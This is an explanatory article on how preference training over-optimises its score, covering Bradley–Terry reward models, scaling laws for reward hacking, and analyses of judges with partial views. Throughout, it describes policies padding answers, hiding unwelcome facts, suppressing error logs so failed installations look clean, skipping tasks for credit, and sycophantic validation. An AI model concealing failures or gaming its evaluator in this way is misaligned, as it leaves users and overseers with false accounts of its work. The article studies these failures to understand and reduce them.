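# Over-optimisation of preference signals: how trained outputs come to look good while hiding their faults

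## What is a preference signal, and what does over-optimising it mean?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, first learns to continue text from the internet. Because that text includes both good and bad answers, the model learns to produce both. To make it a good assistant, developers then train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Thousands of these choices make up a preference signal, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that gets picked.

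The method works well, but its characteristic failure is that an answer can win a comparison without being better. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when further training keeps raising the score while quality stalls or falls. The most troublesome cases are winning answers whose errors or omissions the judge did not notice.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a prompt asks a model for a short summary of a hospital's forty-page annual report. The report covers a year in which waiting times fell by a tenth, a new wing opened and infections after surgery doubled. The infection figures are on page 31. The model is called a policy, the usual term for a system that assigns a probability to every possible answer. It writes two candidates. Summary A: "The hospital cut waiting times by a tenth and opened a new wing, but infections after surgery doubled." Summary B: "The hospital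 had a strong year, cutting waiting times by a tenth and opening a new wing." A judge who has read the whole report picks A.

To turn picks into numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a beating b is a's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to a score r, this becomes

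P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert (2025) stresses in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap matters. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. A comparison records which answer is better but not whether either is good, so one summary still wins when both leave out the infections.

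Nobody can write down r for hospital summaries, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust it until its scores make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For each comparison, they minimise the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. The trained network is a reward model. To train theirs, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, as reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their paid labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

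The Bradley–Terry model treats such disagreement as noise around a real difference in strength. Noise averages out as comparisons accumulate, but an error that all the judges share does not. If nobody reads as far as page 31, summary B may win consistently, and the fitted scores will then show a clear advantage for B.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues ran this loop on a million summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over Reddit users' own summaries, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company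 DeepSeek, describes a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group, so it doesn't need a second large network to predict what score to expect.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can supply the score itself. An answer's score is a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the policy gives the answer divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. The reference policy is the fixed model from which training starts. When this score is used in the Bradley–Terry formula, the recorded picks train the policy directly, raising the probability of A relative to B. DPO still has a score, implicit in the probabilities, and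 Lambert notes that methods of this family remain prone to over-optimisation.

In best-of-n, the developer samples n answers from the policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further.

The judge can also be a language model. Human comparisons are slow and costly, so developers often give a model the two summaries with written instructions and ask for a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, which tells the model, among other things, not to let the length of the answers influence it. AI verdicts can then feed the same pipeline as human ones. In the experiments of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), people liked policies trained on AI feedback as much as those trained on human feedback, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. That is good evidence that AI judges can replace human ones on the qualities that human evaluators notice,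 but it is not evidence about faults that both miss.

### How far the policy has moved

Each of these methods moves the distribution of answers away from where it began, and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far. For each answer the new policy gives, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. If the reference policy wrote A half the time and B half the time, and the new policy always writes A, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69.

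For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512. The final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had KL divergences of 14 and 18. Best-of-n would need about three million samples per prompt to reach 14.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Its higher divergence therefore does not mean that it optimised that much harder, and they warn against comparing methods on this measure. They add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. The measure is more useful within a single method, because a reward model learns from a limited range of answers. The further the policy drifts from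 that range, the less its scores rest on comparisons that a judge has made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, therefore limit divergence according to the number of comparisons available.

### The score and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what tends to happen when training maximises a proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation is an instance of this law in preference training. In experiments, quality often rises at first and falls later. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation strictly, as training in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. A looser definition, which is better for practical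 purposes, also includes training that raises the score without changing quality.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy may earn high scores even on prompts that were not in its training data. It has become better at getting high scores, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

One public example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The update made the model validate almost anything a user said. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject that a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards. The company's benchmarks looked good and users in its trials preferred the new version, though expert testers said it felt off.

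Those users did prefer the new version, so a reward model that misread them cannot be the whole explanation. Their preferences were themselves a poor guide. The phrase "true reward" is ambiguous here. Rafailov and colleagues use it for a hidden quantity that generates the judges' choices, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for what the developers want. The two differ whenever judges choose wrongly. A reward model could reproduce every choice the judges would make and still favour the summary that leaves out the infections. An experiment that treated those judges' choices as the truth would then show no over-optimisation.

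### Padding, omission and concealment

Suppose that after training has run for some time, the hospital summaries score higher than before but are no better, or are worse. At least three different things could have happened, and researchers often call all of them "reward hacking".

The summary may just have become longer. It still reports the infections, but it now gives the waiting-time figure twice and has two sentences on the opening of the new wing. Longer summaries tended to be better in the comparisons, so length raises the score. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main reward models was biased towards length. They asked labellers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. People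 have this bias too. Lambert observes that average users on Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, prefer longer ones. When a summary is padded, the score no longer tracks quality, but a careful reader can still see the fault.

The summary may also have left out the infections, as B did, and a judge who has not read page 31 will not know they are missing. People do catch omissions when they have a short source in front of them. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its published summary, and found that 13 of the published summaries had left out a key point. But a judge with a few minutes to check forty pages sees two fluent sentences and may well score them alike. The score then favours neither including the infections nor omitting them.

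Another version might read, "Waiting times fell by a tenth, a new wing opened, and the hospital kept patient safety under close review." Every word may be true, but the last clause appears where a reader would look for the infection figures, so a judge who might have asked about safety after reading summary B has less reason to ask after reading this one. This is concealment, in which the fault remains and the presentation makes it harder to notice. Unlike plain omission, it uses wording that affects the verdict, so training can favour it. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions to labellers covered both problems. One scale was for missing information and another reserved its top mark for summaries free of misleading implications, but neither helps a labeller who doesn't notice the problem.

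The cases need different remedies. Subtracting the effect of length from the score corrects for padding but not for the missing infections. A judge with page 31 open can deal with the omission, and also with the reassuring clause, as long as the judge doesn't skip the check because of it.

People sometimes say that a model which writes such clauses has been "trained to conceal". The phrase describes what selection favoured. It need not mean that anyone told the model to conceal anything or that the model intends to deceive. Best-of-n shows this most plainly, because the model does not change. Suppose that 2% of its summaries of the hospital report replace the mention of infections with the reassuring clause, and that the judge gives those summaries the highest scores. A single sample then conceals the bad news 2% of the time, best-of-8 15% of the time, and best-of-128 92% of the time.

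Training does something similar to the probabilities themselves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look sound to anyone who checked it on ordinary output. RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β in effect multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales. If the rare answer scores 0.1 higher than the best common one and β is 0.02, its odds relative to that answer rise about 150-fold, so it goes from about 25 times less likely to about 6 times more likely.

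Wang and colleagues use stronger language for exploitation of the judge, which they say includes concealing errors. They write of strategic manipulation, and of a policy that recognises its judge as an object it can manipulate. That may be true of some capable models, but a reassuring clause in a summary cannot establish it, because selection alone would produce the same clause. Stronger evidence would be, for instance, a model that changed its wording according to what it had learned about who was judging, or that mentioned the judge's blind spots in its written reasoning.

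## Why does true quality fall while the score keeps rising?

Researchers saw this pattern in human judgements before anyone had a formula for it. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, letting some drift further from the starting model than others, and asked labellers to compare the results with Reddit users' own summaries. The summaries improved with a little drift but got worse with a lot, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more than ever. Eventually, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

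Finding a general rule takes many more measurements, and human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### An experiment with a gold judge

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold judge and treated its scores as the truth. It had been built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold judge marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and had the gold judge score the results. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

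One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold judge scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked a long-winded definition of a pothole, which the gold judge scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. Single prompts are much more erratic than the averages, but the pothole's score shows that the gold judge has faults too.

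With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more gently. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This was less expected, because a more capable policy might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

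### The two curves

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gold score gained since the start, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly they turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. For an example with invented constants, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

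| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold score gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

A developer with this proxy should stop at 147 samples, where true quality peaks. Going on to 22,000 takes 150 times as much compute and loses a quarter of the gain. The peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

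In the reinforcement learning curve, the loss builds up more slowly because a logarithm grows slowly. The same constants would put the peak at a d of about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400. But Gao and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each method, so this doesn't mean reinforcement learning is that much safer. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping earlier on the same curve.

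Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various shapes and keeping those that fitted the data, not by deriving them from a theory. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to 1,000 samples and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula passed no such test, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

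### Noise shrinks the gain, but something else reverses it

The obvious explanation for the peak in true quality is that the proxy makes mistakes, and choosing the highest score favours answers the proxy overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, the first of their four variants. The same problem occurs in auctions as the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value.

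Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The best estimate of the true reward is then the proxy score multiplied by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, the factor is one half, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a true reward of 1.5 and a score of 4 predicts 2. Even if the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, which lowers the factor to a quarter, the predicted true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for small bounded noise, so neither kind of noise can explain a falling gold score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are less rare, can behave differently.

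True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse in the direction training pushes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. If the hospital summaries in the comparisons run from one sentence to four, the reward model's preference for length may suit them, but a policy that follows it to forty sentences is no longer writing summaries. The rule may have been a simplification that was only ever accurate in a narrow range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

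Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped tracking their labellers' preferences once the outputs changed. It agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback.

True quality can fall even when only a small share of scores are wrong. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built proxies that equalled the true reward except among the proxies' highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. In an invented example, let an answer's score be the fraction of the policy's ordinary answers that it beats. Quality equals the score up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero at a score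 of 1, so 95% of ordinary answers are scored correctly. A single sample has an average quality of 0.48. Choosing the highest-scoring of 6 samples raises this to 0.72, but choosing from 32 lowers it to 0.46 and from 100 to 0.19, while the average score rises from 0.50 for a single sample to 0.99 for the best of 100.

The size of an error therefore matters less than which answers it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same error to every score. It still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n never does harm. However, a correct ranking does not guarantee good training. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), errors that preserve the ranking can slow reinforcement learning, for instance by leaving too little difference between scores to learn from, and some errors that change the ranking are harmless or even useful.

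A rise followed by a fall is thus one of four possibilities that Khalaf and colleagues list. Quality may also improve throughout, decline throughout, or decline and then improve. In their abstract they call the rise and fall inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their list supports. They also state that the average true reward can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward looks like, but this is too general. With best-of-n, the average can change direction twice if quality falls, rises and falls again as the score rises. The claim holds for best-of-n when quality changes direction no more than once.

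Manheim and Garrabrant's third kind, causal Goodhart, arises when the score and the quality have a common cause. Writers who understood the report may produce summaries that are both longer and better, but adding sentences does not add understanding. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their data. They attributed the shortfall in the early gains to noise and the eventual decline, the β term, mainly to extremal errors. This is plausible and fits the finding that β is smaller for larger proxies, which should be more robust, but the experiment did not separate the causes.

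The remaining kind, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when another agent with its own goals knowingly exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their policies were GPT-3 models, far less capable than those of 2026, so the warning applies to extending the curves to current systems.

### The same hump without a reward model

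DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it still over-optimises. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven values of the constant β that controls drift from the reference policy (a different β from the one in the curves above). GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

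As the permitted drift grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs allowed to drift far were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, so the data support a rise and fall but don't settle which formula describes it.

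The usual explanation for RLHF is that the reward model gives unfamiliar answers the wrong scores. This does not carry over directly to DPO, which never scores new answers. Rafailov and colleagues instead point to how loosely the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose labellers compare two summaries of the hospital report many times and split evenly, and the reference policy gave the two equal probability. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other, so it is at its minimum when each summary has 50% and also when each has 1%. In the second case, the remaining 98% belongs to summaries that nobody has compared, and the loss is no higher if those summaries are terrible.

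Real preference datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training can shift probability onto many answers that were never compared. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference between two paths through a small decision tree, all three methods moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data, while the paths in the comparison became less likely.

That last effect, in which the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, is called likelihood displacement, and its cause is still unsettled. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists competing explanations, including that the two answers are too similar and that the implicit reward holds the policy back too weakly. It proposes that the implicit reward lacks normalisation, meaning that the method does not properly account for all the answers absent from the data. Displacement is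 not always a bad sign, since in Rafailov and colleagues' runs the win rate at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only later.

They also found that, for a model of a given size, the accuracy with which its implicit score separated preferred summaries from rejected ones had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries it wrote. That accuracy is the most natural thing to check, but a developer who watched only it would not have noticed when quality peaked and began to fall.

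### What later experiments have confirmed and qualified

The basic pattern also appears with newer models and a different kind of reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. A cheap AI judge determined the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

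A fixed difference in standards between the two judges would shift one curve up or down, but it could not make the curves diverge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could still diverge if the stronger judge's errors changed as the policy changed. They also found that the answers became increasingly uniform and template-like, which supports their view that the policy was exploiting the rubric.

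The role of data is clearer now than when Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for it. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The idea is that comparisons can identify good answers only among those that somebody has compared, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of m answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. If the gain were strictly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

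The rule still held when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments covered only selection and reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training or human judges.

Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL divergence, but this may not hold generally. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. A model with 2.8 billion parameters then over-optimised severely at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. A divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, at least under that objective.

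Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of gathering fresh comparisons as training proceeds. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, their formula adds β d log k to the final gold score. This is because each new reward model learns from the kind of answers the policy now gives, so fewer of the policy's answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on. Ordinary noise still causes errors in the reward models. Because the gain is logarithmic in k, going from one round to two should add more than twice as much as going from three to four.

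Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and a gold judge of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. For most variants the gains slowed after the third round, roughly logarithmically, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

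## Why would hiding a fault earn a higher score than fixing it?

Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts its judges' choices, but they don't help if the judges never opened page 31 of the hospital report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed how training on such judges' choices affects a policy. They assumed that the developer has unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them exactly and a policy that maximises the resulting score. The only flaw in this setup is that the judge sees just part of what happened.

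They had in mind assistants that run commands or read web pages in the background, while the user sees only the outcome and still clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Rating what the judge believes

Call everything that happens during a task a run, and its total true reward the return, G. The judge sees only a log. Several different runs could have produced that log, and the judge gives each of them a probability, B. The apparent return of a run is the average return under those beliefs:

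G_obs(run) = Σ B(possible run | log) × G(possible run), summed over all possible runs.

The judge compares two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their apparent returns, G_obs, as the scores. A reward model fitted to enough of these comparisons recovers G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then maximises the policy's average apparent return, J_obs, although the developer wanted a high average true return, J. DPO leads to the same result because it fits the same comparisons.

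### A silent log

In the main example, an assistant has to install Nvidia drivers, which let a computer use its graphics card, and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The judge reads a log of the commands' output. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failure doesn't appear in the log. The judge dislikes hidden failures more than open ones. Suppose the extra penalty for hiding is 1 point, as in the paper's main experiments, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

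If a log confirms the drivers and then stops, either the assistant did not try to install CUDA, for a return of 1, or it tried, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −5. If the judge gives the second explanation a probability of h, the log's apparent return is (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5), or 1 − 6h.

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. An open attempt returns 11 or −4, which averages 3.5. An attempt with errors suppressed returns 11 or −5, which averages 3. The open attempt is the best policy, but whether it also looks best depends on h:

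| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install it openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install it with errors suppressed | 3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The log of an open attempt shows the judge its true return, so an open failure scores −4. A suppressed failure scores 1 − 6h, where h is the probability the judge assigns to a silent log concealing a failure. Hiding the failure therefore scores higher whenever h is below 5/6. If the judge thinks that probability is 1/2, the hidden failure scores −2, still more than the open one.

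If the penalty for hiding is k extra points, the threshold is 5/(5 + k). A harsher penalty helps only if the judge has some suspicion. With k = 20, the open attempt wins once suspicion exceeds 0.2, but a judge with no suspicion would reward hiding at any penalty. The chance of success does not appear in the formula because the two kinds of attempt differ only when the installation fails. If it never failed, hiding would gain nothing. Hiding beats fixing here because the assistant cannot be sure of fixing the problem, and a visible failure loses more points than a suspicious silence.

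Lang and colleagues also trained policies on this example with a simulated judge, and the policies switched from hiding to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts. The simulated world has only seven states, so the experiment is more a check on the algebra than evidence about language models.

### Two ways to outscore the best policy

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, or zero. Averaged over all of a policy's runs, these become E⁺ and E⁻, and they satisfy

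E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if the judge overrates it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the judge underrates it less (lower E⁻) but the work is worse (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

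Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same run always produces the same log. Under this assumption, a policy that maximises apparent return but is not truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not maximise apparent return.

With h = 0.5, the hiding policy looks 1 point better than the open one but is actually 0.5 points worse, so the gap between apparent and true value grows by 1.5 points. By the equation above, that growth must come from more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Here it comes entirely from overestimation. Half of the attempts fail, and the judge rates each hidden failure at −2 when it is worth −5, so a 3-point error on half of the attempts adds 1.5 points on average.

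The same accounting works for any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so it also covers a policy halfway through training. But because the theorem is close to an identity, it can classify failures without predicting how common or how large they will be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as a bound, under which an inferior policy can score higher only if the judge's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as its true return falls short. In the example, the error shifts by 1.5 and the true return is 0.5 lower.

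"Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically causes false beliefs and scores better for doing so. Like "concealment", the word does not imply intent. In another of the paper's examples, training favours a policy that covers up a bad starting position it did not cause.

### Too much suspicion

Making a trusting judge more suspicious, so that it stops rewarding hiding, can also go wrong, as a second example shows. The assistant has installed Python and now has to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the ordinary log records errors but shows nothing after a success. A "verbose" option adds a long confirmation that the judge would rather not read. A quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose one 4, and a failure −1. If attempts succeed half the time, a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5 and skipping the job 0.

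A silent log now means either a quiet success or no attempt. A judge who gives the quiet success a probability of t values a silent log at 5t. With t = 0.1, skipping appears to be worth 0.5, the quiet attempt −0.25 and the verbose attempt 1.5. The verbose attempt scores highest, which leads to overjustification: the judge gets pages of unwanted output because the judge would not have believed in a success without them.

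With t = 0.9, skipping appears to be worth 4.5, more than either kind of attempt, so the assistant gets credit for an installation it never tried. Lang and colleagues count this as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because the judge slightly underrates quiet successes and has nothing to underrate when the assistant skips the job. The term covers more than its name suggests, since skipping a job does not justify any work.

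The highest-scoring policy switches from verbose installation to skipping at t = 0.3. The quiet attempt is the best policy, but it doesn't score highest at any level of trust, because skipping produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

Suspicion can backfire with CUDA too. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that leaving it alone is the best policy, worth 1, and an open attempt is worth −2.5. If h = 0.9, leaving it alone appears to be worth −4.4. Training then selects an open attempt that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that the assistant has hidden nothing. If h = 0.5, training selects hiding instead. It never selects leaving the installation alone, whatever the value of h, because an attempt that hides failure looks the same as no attempt when it fails and occasionally shows a success.

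In some cases, even a clever judge cannot make up for this, because no pattern of choices leads training to select the best action. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action usually looks identical to a worse one but occasionally produces a different, recognisable result. If the judge favours the shared appearance, training selects the worse action, which always produces it. If the judge favours the other result, training selects a third action that always produces that result.

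### Allowing for what the judge could not see

One problem is that ordinary training treats the judge's verdict as a verdict on what really happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the viewers believed the ball was in the hand could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot to grasp.

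Lang and colleagues tried this on both installation examples. They gave the learning system the judge's exact beliefs about every log, had it find rewards that would explain the judge's choices, and computed the best policy for those rewards. They chose four settings in which ordinary RLHF fails to pick the best policy. Allowing for the judge's limited view recovered the best policy in three of them.

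Three successes in four settings make the method look slightly better than it is. In one of them, the CUDA installation that works 10% of the time, the judge's choices did not determine which policy was best, and the researchers attributed the right answer to luck. The theory guaranteed only the two NumPy successes. In the fourth setting, where CUDA worked half the time and h = 0.5, the policy still hid its errors.

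A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. However many comparisons the judge makes, they therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. If the judge thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits every choice, but so do rewards of 9 for an open success and 11 for a suppressed one. Under the second pair, the suppressed attempt is worth 3.5 and the open attempt 3, so hiding errors is the best policy.

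The judge's choices cannot rule out a change to the returns if it keeps all such averages the same and some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity. The NumPy example has none, because other logs fix the value of skipping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average. Small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the returns when there is no ambiguity. If there is some, a learning system may infer returns that fit every choice but still produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

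The larger obstacle is that, in practice, nobody can write down what a judge believes about every possible run of a real assistant. Lang and Forré suggest describing beliefs by features instead, such as whether the ball is in the hand or whether a proof is correct. The ambiguity then disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough across everything the judge sees to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. If the judge always believes in two features to the same degree, no comparison can show which of them the judge values.

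They also show that the developer's model of these beliefs doesn't have to match the judge's own features, as long as it is rich enough to express them and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, but no experiment has tested this yet.

### What if the judge catches on?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real judges do not average returns over explicit probabilities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion without modelling beliefs. In their model, a policy divides limited effort among several qualities, and effort moves towards the ones the evaluation covers. The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved the same of workers with several tasks in 1991. Wang and Huang's model explains why a summary might leave out the infections, but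 not why it would include a reassuring clause, which raises the score only if the judge has beliefs to influence. The result also follows fairly directly from the assumption that training makes the policy give uncovered qualities less than their full weight.

Wang and Huang add that evaluation falls behind as assistants gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If each interaction needs its own check, and the resources for checking grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of interactions checked shrinks towards zero. The assumption that each needs its own check is doubtful, because one test of the final result can cover many interactions.

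A more important assumption in the original argument is that the judge's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. Once a policy always suppresses its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, and a judge who had noticed this would set h to 1. The judge would then score silence at −5, below the −4 for a visible failure, and the next round of training would favour open installation. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, the average apparent return equals the average true return. Such a judge still misjudges individual runs.

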